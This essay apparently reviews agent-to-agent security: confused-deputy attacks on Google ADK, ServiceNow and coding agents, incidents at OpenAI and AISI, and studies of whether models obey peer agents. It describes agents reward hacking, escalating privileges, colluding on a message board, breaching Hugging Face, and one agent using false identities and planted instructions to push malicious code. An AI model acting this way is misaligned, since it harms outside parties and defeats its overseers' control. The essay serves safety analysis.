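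*AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the Google findings as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the researchers had demonstrated harm. The OECD does not present the entry as its official view. "Incident" seems too strong, because Lisichkin reports no case of anyone getting from one agent to the other outside his own tests, though he sent Google a log of other people's attempts to plant instructions in the repository.

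Because that check was missing, he advises other developers to give each agent a narrow identity instead of a human user's account, and to prevent agents from starting more privileged ones without a control that an attacker can't forge by planting text. GitHub has since built some separation into its product for agent workflows. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents have read-only access by default and separate jobs do the writing, but these protections do not cover write permissions that a workflow's author grants directly.

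### ServiceNow's agents and the administrator's rights

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist feature lets customers deploy agents that call on each other when one can't finish a task alone. In November 2025 AppOmni, which secures such software, published tests by its researcher Aaron Costello.

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records in many related database tables. He also created a user with few rights, who could open tickets but not read anybody else's.

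ServiceNow's access rules enforced that limit, and the user could not directly read a confidential ticket. The platform's prompt injection protection was on throughout the tests.

The user left instructions in their own ticket, and the administrator then asked the first agent to process that ticket. The agent followed the instructions but could not change records, so the platform found a record-management agent that could. This second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give the administrator role to a malicious user and to email out the contents of records.

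By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, so the access rules checked the agents' actions against the administrator's rights. The rules worked as designed when they allowed those actions, because the administrator was entitled to read and edit both tickets.

The salaries example suggested that an agent should act with its user's permissions and not its own. Costello's agents did so, and this did not prevent the copy. That remedy protects against a user who asks for too much, but here the user made an innocent request and a third party's text changed the task. Because the user was an administrator and the agents acted with the user's permissions, the third party gained an administrator's access. To refuse the copy, the system would have needed to know that the request for it came from the ticket's author.

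Three default settings let the first agent recruit the second. Both language models that customers could choose supported "discovery", ServiceNow's name for finding other agents. The platform marked an agent as discoverable as soon as a customer published it. It also put all the agents in a channel into one team, often without users realising, according to Costello. On a reach graph, publishing an agent to a busy channel could add edges to every other agent there, although the administrator who published it had made no decision about them.

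Besides these defaults, the attack required tools that ran autonomously. In supervised mode, the user reviews each action first and could have noticed that summarising one ticket involved editing it to add the contents of another. The Hacker News reported the case as an exploit of default configurations, which is accurate for the discovery and team settings, but Costello lists how a tool runs among the options a customer controls. Another setting, which ServiceNow leaves off by default, can force all of an agent's tools to run autonomously if one of them does.

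ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended these behaviours. It updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly but announced no change to the software. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that this was not a bug in the AI but "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

The reply is defensible as a description of the mechanism, since customers presumably want agents that can find other agents to help them. But nobody can have intended a user with few rights to read confidential tickets, and changing the documentation leaves each customer to learn about the problem and prevent it. AppOmni recommends supervising the powerful tools and splitting agents into small teams, each with a single kind of task. Smaller teams remove edges from the graph, but a misled agent can still use whatever the rest of its team can do.

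### A malicious agent at the other end of a session

In both the Google and ServiceNow cases, planted text had manipulated the agent that made the improper request. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead built an agent that was malicious from the start, a technique it calls "agent session smuggling".

In the set-up, two agents communicated over A2A. A financial assistant had access to a user's investment portfolio and a tool for buying shares. A research assistant, which the researchers had made malicious, supplied market news. When the user asked for news, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant drew the financial assistant into a conversation, which A2A allows.

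In one test the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and its conversation with the user. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for.

The missing safeguard was a requirement that the user confirm the purchase. Checking identities would not have stopped the purchase, because the financial assistant was talking to the agent it had contacted. The user probably wouldn't have seen the purchase happen. The exchange appeared in a developer's view of the system, but Unit 42 expects an ordinary chat window to show only the final answer.

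Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A, and no vendor had a product to repair. It had not seen the attack in real use, and for the share purchase it assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. It mainly recommends that users confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence.

Unit 42 also considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents, since everything inside that boundary is trusted by default. This reasoning works for threats from an outsider's agent but not for AI control, where the operator has deployed the untrusted model inside the boundary and default trust between components is part of the problem.

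### Coding agents that can edit each other's settings

Many programmers run more than one coding agent on the same computer. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that such agents could remove each other's restrictions. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) gives GitHub Copilot and Claude Code as examples.

A coding agent can typically read and write files, and its settings file determines which actions need the user's approval. Rehberger had earlier shown that planted text could lead Copilot to edit its own settings and turn off approvals for later operations. According to Willison, sensibly designed agents could no longer change their own settings after that.

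That check covered only an agent's access to its own settings. With two agents on the same machine, each could still write to the other's settings. An agent that had read planted text could loosen the second agent's restrictions, and the second could then loosen the first's. Rehberger described this as possible with the tools and defaults of the time and "not well mitigated across the board".

The technique works only if both agents can access the same files and an initial injection succeeds. Willison concluded that he should run such agents inside a locked-down container, which would cut off the shared files. He mentions no reply from the vendors. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (March 2026), Kaplan describes repeating the technique independently and argues that it remains effective even as agents get better at protecting themselves.

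Ordinary software reads the second agent's settings when it decides whether to ask the user, so the change takes effect without anyone having to persuade that agent's model of anything. Training the model to question other agents' requests would make no difference, because it never receives a request.

### Was Google's case the first?

Lisichkin's article presents the adk-python findings as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. Earlier disclosures are hard to reconcile with that claim. Rehberger's finding, published almost a year earlier, concerned products that programmers were already using. Costello's tests, nine months earlier, used ServiceNow's own ready-made agents. Unit 42 also published earlier, in October 2025, but it used agents it had built for the purpose, so its work does not contradict the claim.

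The claim could hold if "production" is read narrowly. Costello set up his agents on a platform where he controlled the configuration, whereas Lisichkin found his problem in a configuration that Google was running, open to anyone with a GitHub account. But Lisichkin tested the step from the triage agent to the maintainers' agent in a replica, so he found a real weakness in a live deployment but did not carry out the exploit there. His poster for the security conference DEF CON 34, *I'll just call you*, more modestly describes "one of the first documented" paths of this kind towards a compromise of the software supply chain, and the evidence supports that wording much better.

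### If the first agent were the attacker

In each case, a person chose the goal. Costello, Lisichkin and Rehberger relied on planted text, and Unit 42 gave its research assistant a malicious purpose. The cases are therefore evidence about privileged components and the checks that protect them, not about scheming.

If an untrusted model had taken the first agent's place, the gate at adk-python would still have opened, because it checked only which account posted the comment. The ServiceNow platform would presumably have found another agent for a malicious one to work with, and a coding agent can write to a settings file whatever its motive. Lisichkin also had some trouble persuading the first agent to cooperate, which would be unnecessary with an untrusted model.

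But the researchers also had advantages that an untrusted agent might lack. Lisichkin could read the repository's workflow files, work out which comments started which agents, and practise on a copy. A triage agent with three tools sees little besides pull requests. It would first have to discover that the maintainers' agent existed and how to address it, perhaps from pull requests where maintainers had used it openly. This would be easier for an agent with broad access to the code. An untrusted agent would therefore probably find it easier than the researchers did to get a request sent, but harder to know which request to send.

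The cases also differ in how much a more careful receiving model would have helped. It would have made no difference to the coding agents' settings files or to Google's gate, since both were ordinary software. Once the gate had opened, the maintainers' agent might still have refused, but it was responding to a comment from a genuine collaborator and had no obvious reason to refuse. The ServiceNow and Unit 42 agents had more reason to be suspicious, because their actions had so little to do with the user's request. None of the disclosures includes a success rate, so they can't be used to estimate how often a more suspicious model would have refused.

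## Have AI systems crossed such boundaries without a human attacker?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked outside systems or people. Nobody had planted instructions for these agents or given them a malicious goal. The OpenAI case, which is larger and better documented, began with a confused deputy, although the deputy was ordinary software rather than a trusted model.

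### A package service with more access than its users

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents in them still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and delivering software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could fetch packages from the internet.

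According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads shared one credential for this service. The credential showed that a request came from a research workload, but not which one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, yet Artifactory was not designed to keep its users apart. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident.

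On a reach graph, each agent had an edge to a component that could contact the internet. OpenAI intended that edge to carry only package requests. The agents also had unplanned edges to each other, because any agent could write to the service and the others could read what it wrote.

### From notes to administrator rights

On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It could not open the links, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent probed the package service for a way to reach the internet. It failed, but left a file behind. (OpenAI's list of key events includes an earlier file, from 20 April, so this was not the first time an agent had written to the service.)

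Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, others found such notes and added their own. The agents needed no software flaw to do this, because the credential for installing packages also let them write files.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, helped partly by information from the board. They used a weakness that let a caller make the server send requests to other addresses. The network rules blocked the agents from the internet but allowed the service to use it, and nothing checked whether the service should contact a given address for a given caller.

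On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. The service had renewed a credential without properly verifying it, which gave an ordinary user an administrator's powers. Agents then used those powers to create their own accounts and run commands on the service.

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had administrator-level control.

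OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These repairs fixed particular flaws, but the rebuilt service still accepted requests from agents and could still reach the internet. On 8 July, agents reached an outside website through it again. They also started a new message board, using requests that needed no authentication, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the board no longer depended on the shared credential. Rebuilding the service had erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the new activity while the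 first board was in use, and it believes this training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that built the new board were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a program. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. Most of those that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

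Both ran under reduced safeguards. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products use.

Agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials already exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Any agent that read the message could act as those users. Over the next three days, agents combined stolen credentials with flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle datasets), took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

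Much like Hardy's compiler, the servers used their own authority to process a file that a user supplied, and the result exposed secrets the user had no right to see.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who traced messages to the agents that wrote them.

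Agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service on 13 July. Six days later, in a separate evaluation, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the service that anyone could read. They used it to become administrators and then took control of a research cluster. The second group had gained authority from agents in another run without needing a message from anyone.

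That activity set off an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

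### Did the agents mislead each other?

OpenAI gives three main causes for the incident: impossible tasks, persistence, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. Its blog post describes an agent that planned to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but paused after recognising that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

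This seems to describe some agents accurately, but most had reasons of their own to join. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment. The model could assign several motives to each agent.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
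| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly correct, direct requests from other agents played a part in at most a quarter of the decisions to join. The board mattered more because it supplied credentials, working methods and evidence that others were already doing the same.

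Many agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so their relationship was closer to collusion than to a confused deputy, even though nobody had arranged it in advance. The agents mostly took part willingly, and the deputies were the package service and Hugging Face's servers.

The agents showed that better identification of the sender would not have changed much. Anyone could post to the board under any name. On 13 July, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after one had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 of them published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but it couldn't give that agent the right to direct the others, which no agent had. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

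Deference to other agents occasionally had a good effect. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent refused, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past a security measure), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that refused had also found the Hugging Face credentials. Operators can't rely on such restraint, because it depends on which agent happens to answer.

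### OpenAI's later repairs

After 20 July, OpenAI blocked research workloads from using the package service and then removed the service from that environment. This removed the connection that the earlier repairs had left in place.

OpenAI also changed its general rule so that high-risk workloads may no longer have "direct or transitive" access to the internet and can use only a cached service that particular tasks need. The ban on transitive access matters most because many of the sandboxes had never had direct access. OpenAI now applies separate network controls to each sandbox and to the cluster around it, and has added measures to prevent workloads and compromised services from altering their own network limits.

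OpenAI has also expanded its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors.

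OpenAI is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a warning, including warnings about unauthorized coordination between agents. These rules address the failures of May and June, when people saw the message board but the work continued. Finally, OpenAI is training models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of these plans, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

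### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, found its own case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

The agents went beyond the intended scope of the test, but no technical control enforced that scope. They did not escape from a sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

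In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It needed a maintainer to approve the change, so it researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

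The maintainer was the privileged component here, and the agent tried to misuse the maintainer's authority by making its own request look as if it came from several people. An open platform cannot reliably tell whether different accounts belong to different people, so the maintainer's judgement was the only safeguard.

The agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. This is the closest match in either incident to an untrusted model exploiting another AI's authority. In the Google and ServiceNow cases, human researchers wrote the planted text, but here the agent came up with the idea itself while trying to complete its task. AISI does not report that any AI system obeyed, so the incident shows that a model may attempt this but not how well it would work.

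Agents in different runs also helped each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes could still communicate because they could all read from and write to the same outside service.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and an agent that reuses another's accounts is not an independent case.

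AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful. A member of the public opened code that the agent had sent, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment. AISI discovered the activity because general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

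AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within its rules.

### Reward hacking, persistence or a wider problem?

OpenAI attributes its incident mainly to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by unintended means. During training, the research model increasingly cheated and probed the surrounding infrastructure. Some of this behavior earned reward, so training reinforced it. OpenAI had also trained the model to keep working on hard problems, and agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

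The best evidence for this explanation is where the trouble started. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. That is 22% of the test, but these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones were far more likely to come up:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Impossibility may have caused the misconduct, but unsolved tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board. Both explanations are consistent with OpenAI's account.

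It is less clear how many tasks were really impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. But models produced correct answers for 78% of the tasks, which suggests that the estimate is too high or that the models found some of those answers by other means.

The independent investigation broadly supports OpenAI's account of the agents' motive. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving their tasks. They kept going because they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to learn about that scorer from Hugging Face. But OpenAI's version did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

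Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for others, which is hard to explain if the model cared only about its own score. But many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances or had little of their budget left, so they may have given up very little. OpenAI had also rewarded the model for collaborating in other settings, and the habit could have carried over.

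The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The conclusion about motive therefore has some independent support, but the explanation of where that motive came from relies almost entirely on OpenAI.

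Critics think OpenAI's explanation of the incident, "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", is too narrow because the conditions that led to it are common. They argue that any large collection of tasks will include some broken ones, that developers deliberately train models to be persistent because customers want it, and that security teams will always miss something. In their view, closing each route and penalising each known form of cheating doesn't fix the underlying problem that the model looks for such routes at all.

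AISI's case supports the critics on this point. It came within weeks, mainly involved another company's model, and again combined a persistent agent with a difficult task. AISI found that a misconfigured prompt led some agents to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. But in other runs, agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, so better tasks alone would not have prevented every violation.

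OpenAI says that in preliminary tests, its normal instructions and the software it usually runs around the model cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The July figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do this. They are more relevant to AI companies' internal work, where a model may run with fewer safeguards before anyone has decided whether it is safe to release.

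Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that outside researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would help settle whether OpenAI's explanation is complete.

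### Was any of it scheming?

The agents at OpenAI clearly pursued aims their operators would reject. OpenAI did not want them to cheat on the test, let alone break into another company to do it.

It is harder to tell whether they did so covertly, as scheming requires. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and some tampered with records of their actions to try to fool the scorer. But Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The agents stated their intentions plainly in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read. None tried to warn a human either, and only three to six agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered it.

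Deceiving an automated scorer is a small act of scheming under a broad definition. If scheming requires a lasting aim that the model hides from the people in charge, these transcripts don't show it. They can't rule it out either, because the reviewers could personally read only a small fraction of them and a model might not write down everything that influences it.

The agent at AISI deceived people much more directly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. But the agent deceived outsiders to complete the task its operators had set. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions had real consequences, and to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test.

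The motive affects what developers should change in training, but a model trying to escape could have sent the package service the same requests as a model trying to get a better score, and received the same access. The reward hackers were, if anything, easier to catch, because they scanned the network, overloaded the service until it failed and filled their reasoning with excited remarks about what they had found. A scheming model with the same skills could have used the route sparingly and might not have triggered OpenAI's alerts.

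## How readily do models obey other agents?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec's "chain of command" gives each instruction an authority level, which helps the model decide which instruction applies when two conflict. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

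Another agent is none of these three. In the first version of the Spec, from 2024, the closest rule was about tools. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, it ranked tools below users and required models to treat instructions inside a tool's output as information. The hierarchy doesn't seem to have changed much lately, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the October version with the one before it and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

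Under a rule like the one from 2024, the authority of a peer's message depends on where the harness puts it. If a sub-agent's report reaches the orchestrator as a tool result, the orchestrator should treat any instructions in it as information. But if the orchestrator's assignment reaches the sub-agent as a user message, the sub-agent should treat it as the user's instruction. The rule therefore gives more protection to an agent that reads reports than to one that takes assignments. An agent that reads reports can still be misled by a false claim that contains no instruction. For example, an orchestrator might publish a release because a sub-agent falsely reported that all the tests passed.

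Mowshowitz reports that the October version also has a new note that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This rule applies to the agent that sends the request. It would be useful against a model that is merely eager to finish its task, but a scheming model may not follow the Spec at all.

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec mostly sets rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

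These documents describe what developers want, but models do not always comply. OpenAI says that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). To test adherence, OpenAI samples a model's response to a prompt and has a language model grade it against the Spec. Outside researchers have also tried to measure whether models obey other agents in particular.

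### The same harmful request by three routes

The best-known measurement comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*. They gave each model a tool that could run any command on a computer and told the model to work efficiently and securely. They then tried to get it to install software that would give an outsider control of the machine. The model received the request directly, through a poisoned document store, or from another agent.

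The paper's figures changed a lot between versions. The first version, from July 2025, tested 17 models. The revised version dropped one and added two. It tried six prompts up to three times each on every model, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The last column below is a tally of the results that the revised version lists for each model and prompt.

| Route | First version: vulnerable models (of 17) | Revised version: vulnerable models (of 18) | Revised version: successful model–prompt pairs (of 108) |
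|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 41.2% | 94.4% | about 74% |
| Poisoned document store | 52.9% | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Request from a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% | about 81% |

The revised figures are better to cite because they rest on more prompts. But most of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts. A model that complied only 15% of the time would still comply at least once in 18 independent tries with probability $1 - 0.85^{18} \approx 0.95$. One of the six prompts appears to be the one used in the first version, and the revised rates for that prompt alone are 50%, 50% and 83%, close to the original results.

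In the first version of their paper, Lupinacci and colleagues reported that models were most wary of direct requests, less wary of documents and least wary of peer agents. In the revised results, models are more wary of documents than of direct requests. They are still least wary of peer agents, but the gap with direct requests is only about 7 percentage points when counted by model–prompt pairs.

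The lead is also uneven. Six models complied with more of the prompts when a peer asked than when the request was direct, five complied with fewer, and seven showed no difference. The largest increases were in models that had otherwise resisted well:

| Model | Direct request | Document store | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
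| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

This is the paper's strongest evidence for a peer effect. It makes sense to look for one in the cautious models, because a model that already complies with nearly everything can hardly comply more. This is also the more worrying result for AI control, because operators would presumably give the permissions to a cautious model.

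### Was it the sender or the wording?

The three routes differed in wording as well as sender. The direct requests and the poisoned documents surrounded the harmful command with urgent or manipulative text, which could push a model to comply but could also alert it. In the peer route, the model received only the command. A cautious model may have complied there because a peer asked, or because nothing in the message looked like an attack.

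The more successful route differed between the two styles of wording. With one style, about 61% of direct requests succeeded, compared with 91% of requests through a peer. With the other, 87% of direct requests succeeded, compared with 72% through a peer. The receiving model never saw the wording in the peer route, so it must have acted mainly because of the agent that passed the command along. Some failures in that route may have happened because the first agent didn't pass the command on properly, so the figures could understate how readily the second agent complied.

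A smaller experiment in the same paper gives similar evidence. The researchers replaced the general-purpose tool with one that could only test a network connection, and tried three models. All three still failed when the request was direct or came through a document, but none failed when it came from a peer. In that case, they took only the address the tool needed from the peer's message. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to the lack of manipulative text in the message. The absence of failures with peer requests is hard to explain if models simply trust peers more.

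(A third tool, which looked narrow but had options that could run other commands, brought the success rate back to three out of three.)

### What 18 out of 18 can support

A result of 100% invites the conclusion that every model has this weakness. Suppose that the 18 models were independent random draws from a large population, and that a share $p$ of the population is vulnerable to the peer route. The chance that all 18 would be vulnerable is $p^{18}$. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves out values of $p$ for which this chance is below 2.5%, so its lower end is

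$$p = 0.025^{1/18} \approx 0.81$$

and the interval runs from about 81% to 100%. The same method gives about 73% to 99.9% for direct requests and 59% to 96% for the document store.

These intervals overlap, but the same models took all three tests, so it is better to compare the routes model by model. Only Llama 4 was vulnerable to peers but not to direct requests, and one model can't establish a difference. Three models were vulnerable to peers but not to documents. If those two routes were equally effective, all three differences would favor the same route one time in four. The headline percentages alone therefore provide little evidence that peers are more persuasive, and the case for that depends on the more detailed results for the cautious models.

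The researchers did not choose the models at random. They chose them partly for being popular, and nobody has defined the population the models are supposed to represent. The models are also not independent, because they come from only about seven developers, and models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods. OpenAI and Mistral account for four models each. If all the models from a developer behaved identically, there would effectively be seven observations, and the lower end of the interval would fall to $0.025^{1/7} \approx 0.59$.

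The calculation also says nothing about models that didn't exist yet, and the population it describes is of models that fail at least once under these particular conditions. It would be a mistake to read it as an 81% chance that a given request succeeds. (The figure of about 81% for model–prompt pairs is a coincidence.)

### Does trust between agents increase disclosure?

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary request than installing hostile software. One agent asks another for help and receives more information than it needs.

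In one scenario, a project manager's agent asks for the cost of a team so it can prepare a budget. The agent that holds the personnel records could answer with a single total. If it also lists names, salaries or home addresses, it has disclosed too much. The 19 scenarios cover office work, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony, and all the data are invented. No human takes part in the conversations, and the agents have no tools, so the experiment measures only what agents say.

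For each scenario, the researchers set the minimum information the task requires. Their over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final output goes beyond that minimum. They also assigned a trust score of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to represent how much the agent holding the records trusts the agent asking for them. They ran 1,488 conversations in total. The rates below are for four models in AgentScope, a program for running groups of agents.

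| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Every model disclosed more as the trust score rose. To compare how strongly they reacted, Xu and colleagues calculate what they call authorization drift, which is the variance of a model's over-exposure rate across the three trust levels:

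$$AD = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{\tau} \left( OER(\tau) - \overline{OER} \right)^2$$

Here $OER(\tau)$ is the rate at trust level $\tau$, and $\overline{OER}$ is the average of the three rates. GPT has the lowest drift (0.024) and Llama the highest (0.078). But Llama also has the lowest rate at the middle setting, which the researchers treat as the default, so a developer's choice of the least leaky model would depend on the setting. Variance also doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so drift includes cases like one office scenario, where an agent disclosed too much in 80% of conversations at low trust and 40% at high trust.

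The bigger problem is that the experiment's "trust" score controls how strictly the agent applies the minimum-information rule, how inclined it is to refuse or ask for verification, and how much detail it adds. Raising the score therefore loosens the rules against disclosure, so more disclosure is to be expected. The results show how far several models go when their instructions become more permissive, but not that a model trusts another agent more than it should without such instructions.

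The harness, the software surrounding the model, mattered about as much as the choice of model. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust level, over-exposure was 12% in the AgentScope harness, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen. If the way a harness arranges the conversation can triple the rate, each score describes a model in a particular harness rather than the model alone.

The results are also less precise than the total of 1,488 conversations suggests. These are spread over 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six combinations of model and software, which leaves a little over four conversations per case. Many single-scenario rates are exactly 0% or 100%. The averages are steadier, but small differences between models, such as the one between Qwen and DeepSeek, are weak evidence of a real difference.

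Xu and colleagues conclude that trust forces a trade-off, because it also helps agents complete their tasks. Their evidence that it helps looks like a mistake, since the task success rates they report for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for them plots over-exposure. The trade-off is plausible, but this experiment doesn't appear to have measured it.

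Requests that fell outside the agents' usual business, or that claimed an emergency, led to over-exposure in 41% of conversations, compared with 20% for openly malicious requests such as attempts at impersonation. This difference is relevant to the threat from an untrusted model because a model that already has a legitimate place in the system doesn't need to impersonate anyone, and it can probably come up with an urgent reason for its requests.

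### Do the results hold for newer models?

Lupinacci and colleagues tested no models newer than July 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Xu and colleagues' study dates from October 2025, and its smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was already old by then. Both sets of scores show that widely used models had this weakness at the time, but not how common it is today.

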